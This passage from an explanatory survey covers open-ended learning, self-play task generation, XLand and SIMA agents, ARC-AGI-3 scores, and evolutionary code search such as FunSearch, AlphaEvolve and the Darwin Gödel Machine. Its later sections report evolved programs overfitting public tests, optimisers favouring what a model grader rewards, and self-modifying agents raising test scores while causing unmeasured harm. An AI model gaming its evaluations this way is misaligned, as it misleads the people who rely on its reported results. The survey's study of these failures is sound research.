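The first term favours levels with high scores, in proportion to (1/rank)^(1/β). The second favours levels that the learner hasn't played for a long time, because their scores describe the learner as it used to be. In the main experiments, both ρ and β were 0.1. With those values, three levels might come out like this:

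| Level | Rank by score | Episodes since last played | Score term alone | Staleness term alone | Chance of replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 99.9% | 5% | 90.4% |
| B | 2 | 5 | 0.1% | 25% | 2.6% |
| C | 3 | 14 | under 0.01% | 70% | 7.0% |

The score term puts nearly all its weight on the top level, so without the staleness term the system would rarely return to B and C. The method improved results only when it used both terms.

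On 16 video games with 200 training levels each, learners trained this way scored on average 28% higher on new levels than learners that played every training level equally often. The gain was statistically significant in ten of the games. In two maze tasks, the program moved on to harder levels as training progressed, although it had no labels showing which levels were hard.

In their 2021 paper, Jiang and colleagues extended PAIRED's guarantee to this method and found that it required a change. The original method trains the learner on new random levels as well as on replayed ones. If p is the share of replayed levels, and a program could measure regret correctly, the learner's worst-case regret at equilibrium is within this distance of the best possible:

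2 × (highest score − lowest score) × (1 − p)

When scores range from 0 to 1 and p is one half, that distance is 1, so there is no guarantee. The distance shrinks to zero if the learner trains only on replayed levels and plays new ones only so the program can score them. The learner then trains on less data, yet in the racing game it drove better on copies of 20 Formula One tracks after half as many updates. In the mazes, both versions of the method outperformed PAIRED after less than a tenth as much training.

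The random generator is the weak point because, in a large space of possible levels, it may almost never produce one at the edge of the learner's ability, especially once the learner is good. ACCEL, the method in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022), therefore builds on levels that have already proved useful. After the learner trains on a level, the program makes a few small edits, such as adding or removing blocks, and adds the edited level to the store if its estimated regret is high enough. This is an evolutionary algorithm in which the candidates are levels and their fitness is regret. It assumes that a small edit usually changes regret only a little.

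ACCEL started with empty rooms and built up complex mazes. On new test mazes, its learner solved nearly all, while the learner that used replay alone solved fewer than 80%. In the walker's world, ACCEL reached courses about as complex as POET's with less than 0.05% as much simulated experience, on one graphics processor. Much of the reduction comes from training one general walker instead of a population of specialists. However, the experiments didn't directly compare ACCEL with POET's population method, which would have taken too much computation to run.

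### Tasks that a language model picks and writes

Someone still has to decide what can vary between levels. If only the positions of blocks can change, the learner will never practise opening a door. Jiang and colleagues warn that training on generated levels won't make an agent robust if those levels leave out important features of the situations where people will use it.

A task written as computer code can include anything a computer can simulate. This removes the fixed list of obstacles, but it also makes novelty easy to produce again. An agent that has learned to collect 16 stones can learn to collect 17, then 18. Each task is new and learnable, and regret can't be used to detect that the series is pointless.

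*OMNI* (2023), short for "Open-endedness via Models of human Notions of Interestingness", has a language model judge which tasks are interesting, on the theory that a model trained on human writing has picked up much of what people find worthwhile. In its successor, *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), a language model also writes environments as code. A language model used as a judge may keep favouring the same few ideas, as the models in the Picbreeder experiment did.

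*TRACE* (2026) gives the language model the narrower job of writing an environment that teaches a given skill. The prompt describes the skill, what the agent currently does wrong and what it should do instead, and includes examples of the failure. The environment's code must start new scenarios from a random seed, show the agent its situation, list the allowed actions and calculate the reward. A person or another program still has to diagnose the failure correctly, but nobody has to judge whether the task is interesting in general.

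### Language models that set themselves problems

A language model can also play both roles, setting problems and solving them. *Absolute Zero* (2025) does this with short computer programs. Suppose the program doubles a number and adds one, so that an input of 3 gives 7. It can provide three kinds of problem:

- **Deduction:** given the program and the input 3, predict the output.
- **Abduction:** given the program and the output 7, find an input that produces it.
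- **Induction:** given several inputs with their outputs and a short description, write the program.

For the first two kinds, the model looks at a few earlier examples and proposes a new program with an input. The system runs the program to check that it works, is safe, and always gives the same output. That output then serves as the correct answer. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) explains that the model gets rewards for both the quality of its tasks and the accuracy of its solutions. The solver must be able to learn from a task, so tasks that it always or never solves are of little use.

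R-Zero, which Chengsong Huang and colleagues introduced in the same year, generates mathematics questions instead. It starts with two copies of one model, a challenger and a solver. According to *Learning What to Practice* (2026), the challenger's reward depends on how uncertain the solver is, with a penalty for repeating questions. A question is probably too easy if the solver gives the same answer ten times out of ten, but near the limit of the solver's ability if its answers are split.

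R-Zero has no outside check on the answers. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) describes it as learning "purely from internal verification signals". A related system, Agent0, treats the solver's most common answer as the correct one. If the solver answers 12 six times and 15 four times, training will make 12 more likely, even when 15 is correct. Questions with split answers earn the challenger the most, but they are also the ones on which the majority is most likely to be wrong. Absolute Zero avoids this by running code to check answers, but it can only set problems that can be checked this way.

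### How the loop breaks down

Later work suggests that these loops don't keep improving on their own. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, reports a study that traced their stability to which data the system admits to training and whether something outside the model anchors the reward. If either the data selection or the outside anchor fails, the study argues, collapse is the normal outcome.

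*G-Zero* (2026) extends the method to open-ended questions, which have no answer that a program could check. One part of the system proposes questions with hints, and it is rewarded more when a hint strongly changes the probability that the answering model gives to a response. The main results cover two rounds of training. In an exploratory third round with an eight-billion-weight Llama model, the system's quality filter rejected all 1,994 candidate pairs of answers because the responses had become too short. The paper attributes this partly to odd hints that had a large effect on the probabilities but no longer gave useful guidance, and partly to a training formula that favored shorter answers.

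Generated tasks can lose variety before they lose accuracy. *Tool-R0* (2026), which trains models to use software tools, found that a model asked in general terms for diverse tasks tends to repeat a few likely patterns. Its program therefore randomly chooses each task's subject area, conversation type, number of available tools and number of tool calls in the correct answer, and the generator has to write a task that fits. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* instead adds a small number of human-labelled examples to keep both the topics and the answers from drifting. Both remedies bring back some of the human design that self-play was meant to replace.

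### Generated worlds for language-model agents

Some researchers generate whole environments for agents that use tools. *Agent World Model* (2026) describes 1,000 of them, covering everyday situations. Code runs each environment and a database records its state. If the task is to move an appointment, the training program can check the database for the change instead of relying on another model to judge success. A database also tends to track what has happened more reliably than a language model does. Agents that trained only in these environments did well on three benchmarks that the environments were not built to match. This is among the best evidence so far that invented tasks can teach skills that are useful elsewhere, although it comes from the team that built the environments.

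Other systems adapt the tasks as the agent learns. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains agents to answer questions by searching for information. A proposer writes questions that are hard for the current solver but whose answers the system can verify. The resulting agents matched or outperformed strong agents trained on human-prepared questions. *Learning What to Practice* records the causes of the solver's repeated errors and bases new questions on them.

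These systems reuse older ideas. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) uses prioritized replay to choose among its stored levels. SPADE, described in *Learning What to Practice*, stores each past environment with a regret score and labels for the skills it exercises, then uses the stored environments to guide the writing of new ones.

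## How general are the agents these methods have trained?

People use "general" for two different abilities. An agent can do well on new tasks from the family it trained on, like a walker that crosses obstacle courses it hasn't seen before. Or it can do well in fields that have little in common, such as video games, mathematics and booking flights. Training on generated tasks has mostly produced generality within a family, and a family can leave out almost everything people do even if it contains more tasks than anyone could ever play.

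Another definition is based on how well an agent learns instead of the skills it already has. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize, 2026) defines artificial general intelligence as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. By that standard, an agent that has mastered a thousand games may be less general than one that quickly learns a game it has never seen.

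### XLand

In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) built XLand, a space of simulated 3D games, and tried to train agents that could play any of them. Each task combined a world (a landscape with ramps, coloured objects and up to three players), a goal for each player, and the policies of the other players.

The goals were logical formulas built from simple relations, such as being near something, being on it, seeing it or holding it. Hide-and-seek needed only one relation, whether one player could see the other. A player earned a point for each time step, out of 900, in which its goal was true.

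Formulas of this kind allow more than 10^37 different two-player games, and a world of nine by nine tiles can have more than 10^16 layouts. The games vary less than these counts suggest, because replacing a purple sphere with a yellow one creates a different game with almost the same challenge.

To filter out random tasks that were too easy or too hard, the program had the agent and a randomly moving player try each task ten times. With thresholds that Stooke and colleagues give as examples, it kept the task only if:

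- the agent beat the random player by at least two points every time, so the task wasn't hopeless;
- the agent never scored above 450, so it hadn't already mastered the task;
- the random player averaged under five points, so doing well took some skill.

Population-based training adjusted the thresholds as the agents improved.

Stooke and colleagues also needed a measure of progress that would reveal failures. They divided the agent's score on each game by the best that a mixture of known agents could achieve, then ranked the games from worst to best. Here are two agents with invented scores on five games:

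| Agent | Worst game | Second worst | Median | Second best | Best | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.40 |
| All-rounder | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.38 |

The specialist has the higher average, but the all-rounder ranks higher under the method Stooke and colleagues used. They compared agents only at percentiles up to the median, and counted one agent as better if it did at least as well at every one of those percentiles and strictly better at one or more.

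The researchers trained five generations of agents, each starting by imitating the best agent of the previous one. In the first two, agents earned rewards for reaching a goal and then for undoing it, which pushed them to keep changing things. The final agent scored 82% at the tenth percentile and 112% at the median on test games it had never played. Scores could exceed 100% because they were measured against other trained agents, not perfect play. In a separate comparison, removing task selection cut the score at the tenth percentile by about 65%, while removing population-based training cut it by about 20%.

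The final agent scored on 95% of the test tasks. A person couldn't have scored on the rest either; some, for example, required making an unwilling opponent pick something up. This is the basis for the claim that the agent could score on every test level a human could solve. The claim is weaker than it sounds, because one point out of 900 counted as scoring and the test games came from much the same generator as the training games.

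The 42 tasks the researchers wrote by hand were a harder test. The agent could play versions of capture the flag and hide-and-seek without training on either, but it never scored on some others. In one, it fell into a chasm and got stuck; no training world had contained a pit without a way out. It also couldn't build several ramps in a row or lure a player who was following it onto a particular floor.

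The agent learned an easier version of the luring task with half an hour of further training. On a selection of the hand-written tasks, it averaged 39% of the maximum score before this kind of training and 77% afterwards. Agents trained from scratch for the same half hour averaged about 9%. So training in XLand helped the agent learn similar tasks faster, including some it had initially failed.

### Learning a new task within minutes

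XLand's successor tested how fast an agent could learn. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023) added rules that changed the objects. For example, when a yellow sphere came near a black cube, both might vanish and a purple cube appear. The program could hide a rule, so the agent, AdA, had to discover it by experimenting.

AdA got several trials at each task, each lasting 10 to 40 seconds. The program reset the world between trials but not AdA's memory. Reinforcement learning therefore favoured networks that explored in the early trials and used what they had found in the later ones. During testing, the network's weights stayed fixed, so anything AdA learned about a new task had to be in its memory. On one test task, it spent the first trial or two combining different objects, then collected the right ones more and more efficiently.

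Extra trials improved AdA's score on more than 80% of the test tasks. On 30 hand-written tasks, its scores rose from trial to trial about as steeply as those of human players. The human players reported lag, which may have lowered their scores, so the comparison is better evidence of how fast AdA and the humans learned than of how well they played.

Bauer and colleagues then varied the ingredients:

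- **Model size.** Larger networks did better, especially on the hardest tasks and when they had several trials. But a network with 265 million weights in its main part did worse than one with 23 million unless it began by imitating a smaller teacher.
- **Number of tasks.** Agents that trained on a pool of 25 billion tasks did better than agents that trained on 200 million, and the difference was greater for the larger network.
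- **Curriculum.** Filtering out unsuitable tasks worked much better than choosing at random, and choosing by estimated regret worked better still, particularly over many trials.
- **Memory.** Networks that could look back over their earlier experience adapted well, while a plain recurrent network did not. A longer memory helped further.

Training AdA on more tasks of the same kind could not teach it skills that those tasks didn't involve. For example, people could solve a task that required using one object as a tool to move another, but AdA could not. Such situations are extremely rare in XLand. Human demonstrations helped AdA on some tasks but didn't overcome the limits of its training.

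### From XLand to SIMA 2

While AdA learned everything from scratch in a world of coloured shapes, Google DeepMind's later agent, *SIMA 2*, started with a foundation model. The SIMA Team (2025) trained the small Gemini Flash-Lite model to play commercial 3D video games. The agent sees only the screen and acts through a keyboard and mouse.

Most of the agent's gameplay data came from people. The agent first learned to imitate them, then trained with reinforcement learning on tasks that people had also mostly suggested. It came close to human performance on the games it had trained on.

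Gemini's general knowledge was not enough to play these games. Without gameplay training, Flash-Lite succeeded at 3.2% of the tasks and the larger Gemini Pro at 7.0%, even after considerable work on the prompts. But gameplay training alone didn't carry over well to new games. In Minecraft, the earlier SIMA 1, which had learned from human players but had no Gemini model, completed two of 50 types of task, while SIMA 2 completed 26. Neither had been trained to play Minecraft, though Gemini had probably learned a good deal about it from text and pictures. SIMA 2 could also follow instructions in French and German, although its gameplay data was in English.

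These comparisons suggest that Gemini supplied most of the breadth and human players supplied most of the motor skill. They don't fully separate the two contributions, because SIMA 2 was also trained with reinforcement learning. The training also lowered scores on tests of mathematics and science, by 15% and 20% relative to the original Gemini model.

The agent later trained on its own rated attempts at tasks. In the full setup, one Gemini model proposes the tasks, and another watches a video of each attempt and rates it from 0 to 100. The SIMA Team first tested the method without the task proposer, using a fixed list of tasks in ASKA, a Viking survival game that the agent had not trained on. Over several rounds, scores rose above 50, the threshold for success, and sometimes above those of human players.

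This is good evidence that the agent could improve without new human demonstrations. But people chose the list of tasks, so the experiment doesn't test whether Gemini can invent useful ones. Some of the gain could also come from the agent learning what Gemini rates highly, even though the SIMA Team checked the ratings against a small set of human judgements.

The SIMA Team also reports that its agent improved itself using tasks that Gemini set, and in worlds created by Genie 3. Genie 3 is a world model, a network that generates an interactive scene from a description or an image and updates it as the user moves. Even there, the agent already had Gemini's knowledge and skills learned from people.

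World models could remove the fixed list of objects that limited XLand, but they are not yet reliable simulators. The public version of Genie 3 limited sessions to 60 seconds. Its 2026 successor, Genie 4, allows two minutes, according to kv.by's *Google представила ИИ-модель Genie 4*, and some testers are exploring it as a source of training environments for robots. Two minutes would be long enough for several of AdA's trials. The greater problem is that objects can still change appearance or position during a session, which would make it hard for an agent to discover a world's rules.

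### Unfamiliar games in 2026

ARC-AGI-3 tests the kind of learning that AdA showed, but on games unlike XLand's. Its turn-based puzzle games come without instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. People with no preparation solved all 135 games, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* (2026).

The benchmark compares the number of actions a model takes with the number taken by the second-best of ten first-time human players:

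score for a level = (human actions / model actions)², up to a maximum of 1

If the person needs 10 actions and the model needs 20, the model scores 25%. This makes it hard to score well by trying everything.

When ARC Prize released the benchmark in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%. In July, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness (the software that connects a model to the game), which is the figure to use for a like-for-like comparison.

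The same model scored 99.9% with a different harness. The standard one carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep, while the other also preserves its reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar jump for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Memory therefore matters here, as it did for AdA. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepts settings like these if they are available to all users and were not developed for the test.

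High scores achieved with software written for a particular game may not carry over to other games. With a hand-built harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game the harness's builders knew and 0% on one they didn't.

Nobody could test AdA on these puzzles without rebuilding it, because its network is built to take XLand's views, goals and rules as input. Models like GPT-6 Astra are pretrained on human data and then trained with reinforcement learning, and the same model can also write code or do mathematics. On present evidence, that approach has produced much more general agents than training from scratch in generated worlds. We can't infer from this comparison what AdA's method could do with equal resources, since AdA had only about half a billion weights.

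### Generated tasks in the training of leading models

Generated tasks may also have contributed to these scores. They can help language-model agents, as the 1,000 environments in *Agent World Model* did. The SIMA Team's account is unusually clear about which training tasks came from people and which came from a model, but much less is clear about the tasks used to train Claude Opus 5.

ARC Prize attributes Opus 5's gain on ARC-AGI-3 to stronger reasoning. Anthropic hasn't explained the gain, according to The Decoder, which considers reinforcement learning on similar puzzles a plausible cause. Opus 5 was the first Anthropic model developed after the benchmark's format became public, but that doesn't show that Anthropic trained it on such puzzles.

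Witness, a private set of puzzle games, provides some indirect evidence. Its creator, Guanghan Ning, found that Opus 5's improvement over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was far smaller on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. In a game built from common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

Ning thinks this pattern fits training on data from the same genre, though his test can't identify what data Anthropic used. Even if he is right, people could have written the puzzles. To measure what generated tasks contributed, a developer would have to train the same model with and without them, much as Stooke and colleagues did when they switched off XLand's task selection.

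## What changed when language models began to write the variations?

Random edits nearly always break code, because changing a single character can stop a program from running or make it do something else. A small change to a neural network's weights usually has only a small effect, so selection can improve the network step by step.

Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Evolution through Large Models*, measured how much this matters by planting up to five bugs in a short function that adds four bits and returns the remainder after division by 2. The bugs were four wrong variable names and a 3 in place of the 2. They then counted how often a single mutation fixed every bug. The success rate of random mutation fell exponentially as bugs were added, and none of 100,000 attempts fixed all five. If a random edit had one chance in 100 of fixing any given bug, it would have one chance in ten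 billion of fixing all five. A language model with 300 million weights, tiny by today's standards, could fix all five in one edit.

The model had learned from changes that programmers had made to code on GitHub, a site for sharing software. Each example consisted of a file, the programmer's note about the change, and the change itself. Given a new file and a note such as "Small change to make_walker function", the model writes an edit that a person might have made, so it often changes several lines together when they depend on one another. This training isn't essential, since OpenAI models given only instructions or examples in a prompt fixed the bugs more reliably.

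In their main experiment, Lehman and colleagues used the model as the mutation operator in MAP-Elites to evolve Python programs that build two-dimensional walking robots. They started with one mediocre design written by hand and ended with hundreds of thousands of working programs. The model had seen no such robots in its original training. Lehman and colleagues argue that neither the model alone nor evolution with random edits could have come close to this result.

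### One cycle of FunSearch

FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system, applied the same idea to open problems in mathematics. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, tested it on cap sets. A cap set is a collection of vectors, each a list of n digits that are 0, 1 or 2. No three different vectors in it may add up to a multiple of 3 in every position. The problem is to find the largest such collection.

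The researchers wrote most of the program themselves. It starts with an empty set and keeps adding the vector with the highest priority that doesn't break the rule. Only the function that assigns priorities evolves. The initial function gives every vector the same priority. If ties go to the vector that comes first in numerical order, the program collects every vector made up of zeros and ones, for a total of 256 in eight dimensions.

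One cycle works like this:

1. The system picks one of several "islands", populations that evolve separately, and draws two priority functions from it. It favours high scores and short code.
2. It puts both functions into a prompt, the worse one first, labels them version 0 and version 1, and adds the opening line of a version 2.
3. The language model writes version 2.
4. The evaluator runs the program with the new function and counts the vectors. It discards functions that crash, take too long or give an invalid set.
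5. The system stores the remaining functions with their scores.

The system periodically clears the worse half of the islands and restarts each with a copy of one of the best functions from the other islands.

After about a million samples from the language model, FunSearch found a function that collects 512 vectors in eight dimensions, more than anyone had found before. Because the result is a short program instead of a list of vectors, people can learn from it. On a related problem, the researchers noticed that an evolved function treated twelve coordinates as four groups of three, and used this symmetry to find better constructions.

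### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind presented in 2025, does this on a larger scale. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, compare it with FunSearch:

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| What evolves | one function of up to 10 to 20 lines | whole files of up to hundreds of lines |
| Samples from the language model | millions | thousands |
| Time to score one candidate | up to 20 minutes on one processor | hours, on many processors at once |
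| Scores | one | several at once |

The user supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a function that scores the result. Novikov and colleagues illustrate one cycle with a program that trains an image classifier. The system draws a parent with an accuracy of 0.862 from its archive, along with an earlier program that reached 0.796. It puts the code and scores of both into a prompt with a request for an improvement. The model's output includes a comment that the network is small for the task and a proposal to use six blocks of layers instead of three and a different optimiser. Each change is written as the text to find and the text to replace it with. The system applies the changes, runs the new program on easy tests and then harder ones, and stores it with its scores.

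For many of the mathematical problems, the evolving program is a search method. It gets a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve on the best construction found so far. Programs that make large gains from a poor start tend to do best early on, and those good at fine adjustments do best later.

### What AlphaEvolve found, and who could check it

AlphaEvolve's best-known result concerns matrix multiplication, which takes up most of the computation in neural networks. Multiplying two 4×4 matrices normally takes 64 multiplications. Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs 7 multiplications instead of 8 for 2×2 matrices, and applying it twice gives 49 for 4×4 matrices. AlphaEvolve started with an ordinary gradient-based program for finding such methods. Over 15 mutations, it changed the program's optimiser, starting values and error measure, among other things. The evolved program found a method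 that multiplies 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications.

Saving one multiplication matters because the method also works on a matrix divided into blocks. For two matrices with 1,024 rows and columns, applying it at five levels of nested blocks takes about 10% fewer multiplications than Strassen's method. As Novikov and colleagues note, other methods with fewer than 49 multiplications already existed, but they don't work on blocks. The evaluator rounded every number to a whole or half number, so the method is exact, and anyone can confirm it by multiplying out the terms.

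On more than 50 other mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known construction in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%. In 11 dimensions, it found an arrangement of 593 non-overlapping spheres that all touch a central sphere of the same size, one more than the previous record. Some gains were much smaller, such as lowering one bound from 0.380926 to 0.380924. The mathematicians Javier Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao suggested most of the open problems on which it made progress and advised on how to set them up, so we can't infer from the 20% how it would do on open problems in general.

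The engineering results are harder for outsiders to check, because Google measured them on its own systems:

- **Data centres.** AlphaEvolve evolved a short formula for deciding which machine should run a job. It did better than the existing rule in a simulator, on recent data that hadn't been used in the search. After Google introduced it everywhere, it recovered on average 0.7% of the company's computing resources.
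- **Training Gemini.** AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide large matrix multiplications into pieces. Half of the matrix sizes guided the search, and the other half tested the result. The operation ran 23% faster on average, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.
- **Chip design.** AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from a circuit, and the chip's designers confirmed that it still worked. Other design software also caught this improvement independently.

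Bogdan Georgiev, Tao and two colleagues later applied AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025). According to *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026), AlphaEvolve rediscovered most of the best known constructions and improved several. Other researchers have adapted it to optimise encryption code for Google's chips. Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve* now documents the system for customers.

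People still do a lot of the work. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts who used AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering which constraints and scores would lead it to valid solutions.

### Fewer samples, better prompts and new model designs

ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system, tries to get similar results from fewer samples. It balances promising parent programs against less explored ones, rejects new programs that are too similar to old ones, and learns which of several language models to use. *ShinkaEvolve* (2025) reports a better solution than AlphaEvolve's to the problem of fitting 26 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. According to *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026), the run took 150 generations and cost about $12.

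Part of this efficiency came from the prompt. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt included the best known result, advice to put larger circles in the middle and smaller ones at the edges, and a recommendation to use a particular optimisation library. Gideoni and colleagues reached the published result in all three of their runs with that prompt, but in one of three with a prompt that contained little expert knowledge.

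GEPA evolves prompts for language models and leaves the models' weights unchanged. It runs a prompt on some tasks. A language model then reads the record of the run, including the reasoning and any use of tools, works out what went wrong, and rewrites the prompt. The record gives GEPA more to learn from than a score alone.

GEPA also keeps prompts with different strengths. Suppose prompt A solves tasks 1 and 2, and prompt B solves only task 3. Choosing by average score would drop B, but GEPA can keep it and combine its lessons with A's. *GEPA* (2025) reports that the method reached higher final scores than GRPO, the main reinforcement learning rival to evolution strategies, even though GRPO had 24,000 attempts to learn from. GEPA also scored 12% higher than the leading prompt optimiser on the 2025 AIME.

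ASI-Evolve applies the same kind of loop to AI research. It draws on existing knowledge, designs a change, runs the experiment and analyses the result before designing the next change. *ASI-Evolve* (2026) claims breakthroughs in model architecture, training data and training algorithms, and reports that one of its model designs also helped predict how drugs bind to their targets. These areas are much harder for evolution than cap sets, because each experiment takes a lot of computation and its result is only indirect evidence that the change was good. People still have to define the problems.

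### How much does the evolution contribute?

To test whether a language model that writes good code could find many of these solutions without evolution, Novikov and colleagues gave the model the same starting program every time instead of programs from the archive. The results were clearly worse on matrix multiplication and on the problem of touching spheres. Building on earlier programs therefore helps, but this doesn't mean that AlphaEvolve's elaborate way of choosing them is necessary.

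Gideoni and colleagues compared ShinkaEvolve with two much simpler methods. In independent sampling, the model writes many programs separately and the best is kept. In sequential sampling, the model writes a batch of programs, is given a random selection of those that ran, and writes another batch. Scores aren't used until the end, so any program that runs can have descendants.

Each method had a budget of $20 per problem, the same minimal prompt and models from the Gemini 2.5 family. The table shows results for five of the nine mathematical problems. AlphaEvolve's results are included only for reference, since it probably had a much larger budget and more help from experts.

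| Problem | Better is | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty inequality | lower | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Circle packing | higher | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| Heilbronn triangles | higher | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | higher | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
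| Touching spheres, 11 dimensions | higher | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |

Across the nine problems, independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four, and sequential sampling did so on six. Gideoni and colleagues could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, so the result on any one problem might be partly due to luck. However, they had tuned ShinkaEvolve's settings to improve its performance, and one of its creators helped them run it.

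The simple methods also did well in programming contests that require good approximate solutions to hard optimisation problems. With 50 programs each, both beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten problems. In machine learning competitions, sequential sampling did at least as well as AIDE, a specialised evolutionary system, in six of ten. Independent sampling did so in only two, so access to earlier attempts seems to matter more on some tasks than on others.

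Changing the problem helped more than changing the search method. On the uncertainty inequality, every method improved the previous bound of 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem so that the programs could search a larger class of functions, and all three methods they tested reached 0.3482. The second gain was about 20 times as large as the first, and it came from rewriting the problem, which people still do by hand.

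One objection is that $20 is too little for selection to show its value. This fits the problem of touching spheres, where AlphaEvolve did far better than any of the cheap runs. But Gideoni and colleagues cite Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), who spent hundreds of dollars per experiment in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* and still found a very simple method competitive with AlphaEvolve at proving open theorems.

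Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, recorded 121 runs of 100 steps each, using four evolutionary systems on 16 tasks. The best program at the end of a run typically had only four to six ancestors, so most of the steps had gone into branches that did not lead to it. About 30% of the lines of code that the models added were exact copies of lines deleted earlier in the same lineage.

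The most common kind of edit adjusted the numbers in a program, which doesn't require a language model. Pelleriti and colleagues took programs from the middle of runs and tuned their numbers with Bayesian optimisation, a standard method that uses earlier trials to choose the next values. In 13 of the 15 cases they compared, 24 tuning trials matched or beat the full run's best score. On one geometry problem, the full run reached 0.521 and the tuned program reached 0.886. The search had still produced the structure of these programs, so tuning could replace mainly the later part of the run.

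These studies suggest that most of the improvement over older genetic programming comes from the language model's edits, and some from letting it see earlier programs. They give much less support to complicated rules for choosing parents. AlphaEvolve's improvement in matrix multiplication took 15 mutations, which shows that long chains of edits sometimes matter, but nobody has published a test of whether a simple method with the same budget would have found it.

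### Why everything depends on the evaluator

All these systems, including the simple ones, need an automatic evaluator that uses little compute and is hard to fool. Language models often produce ideas that sound right but are wrong, and the evaluator removes them. Romera-Paredes and colleagues therefore chose problems that are hard to solve but easy to check, and Novikov and colleagues left out tasks that need manual experiments.

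The search takes a lot of computing because it tests so many candidates. AlphaEvolve can use about 100 hours of computing on each one, or 100,000 hours for a thousand candidates. One way to reduce this is to use a test that needs less computing during the search. In *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, Yu, Gong and colleagues (2026) evolved optimisation methods that have to learn, and gave each candidate only a quarter of the training that the final one received. This works only if the candidates that look best after a little training are also among the best after more.

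An evaluator can also reward luck. Gideoni and colleagues used several methods to evolve programs that answer competition mathematics questions by calling a language model several times and combining its answers. Because the model's answers vary, so do the scores, and the top scorer among 50 candidates was probably lucky as well as good. The winners' accuracy dropped by more than 10% on new questions, and a plain majority vote over several answers did better than any of the winners. Retesting the most promising candidates on more questions fixed much of the problem.

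Even an evaluator without such noise may test only part of what people want. In the programming contests, Pelleriti and colleagues rescored programs on hidden tests that the search never used. Two of the four systems overfitted on at least 30% of their problems, meaning their public scores rose while their hidden scores didn't. On one problem, ShinkaEvolve improved its public score but lost 1,610 rating points on the hidden tests, while another system gained 1,606.

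AlphaEvolve can use a language model to grade qualities that are hard to express as a formula, such as how simple a program is. Selection will then favour whatever the model scores highly, which may not be what people would prefer, as happened with the grey patterns in the Picbreeder experiment.

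## Can AI agents evolve their own code?

AlphaEvolve improves the programs people give it, but people still write its search procedure. If a system could also edit that procedure, one good change might make the next one easier to find.

In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a system that can rewrite its own code. According to Yu and colleagues, a proof searcher must first prove that the rewrite will increase expected utility, the average value of the machine's results by a measure chosen in advance.

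Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Darwin Gödel Machine* why it isn't practical to require proof that a change to an agent's code will help. For example, a tool for running tests that was designed for one set-up may confuse a coding agent in another. Whether the tool helps depends on how the language model was trained and on the tasks it gets, and nobody knows how to prove that it will help without very restrictive assumptions.

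The Darwin Gödel Machine changes its own code and measures the results without first proving that the change will help, much as natural selection acts on mutations that nobody has checked. This makes self-modification practical, but it gives up the guarantee that each change is an improvement. A change that raises the test score may still do harm that the tests don't measure.

### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

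An agent here consists of a language model and the code around it, which determines what the model sees, which tools it can use and what happens to its answers. The system works like this:

1. The archive starts with one simple agent. It has a tool for running commands and an editor that can only show or overwrite whole files.
2. The program picks a parent from the archive. It favours agents that score well and have few working children, but every agent has some chance.
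3. A language model reads the record of a task the parent attempted, including the test results, and proposes one general improvement to the agent.
4. The parent receives the proposal as an ordinary programming task and edits a copy of its own code.
5. The resulting child attempts ten benchmark tasks. If it does well enough, it attempts more.
6. If the child runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

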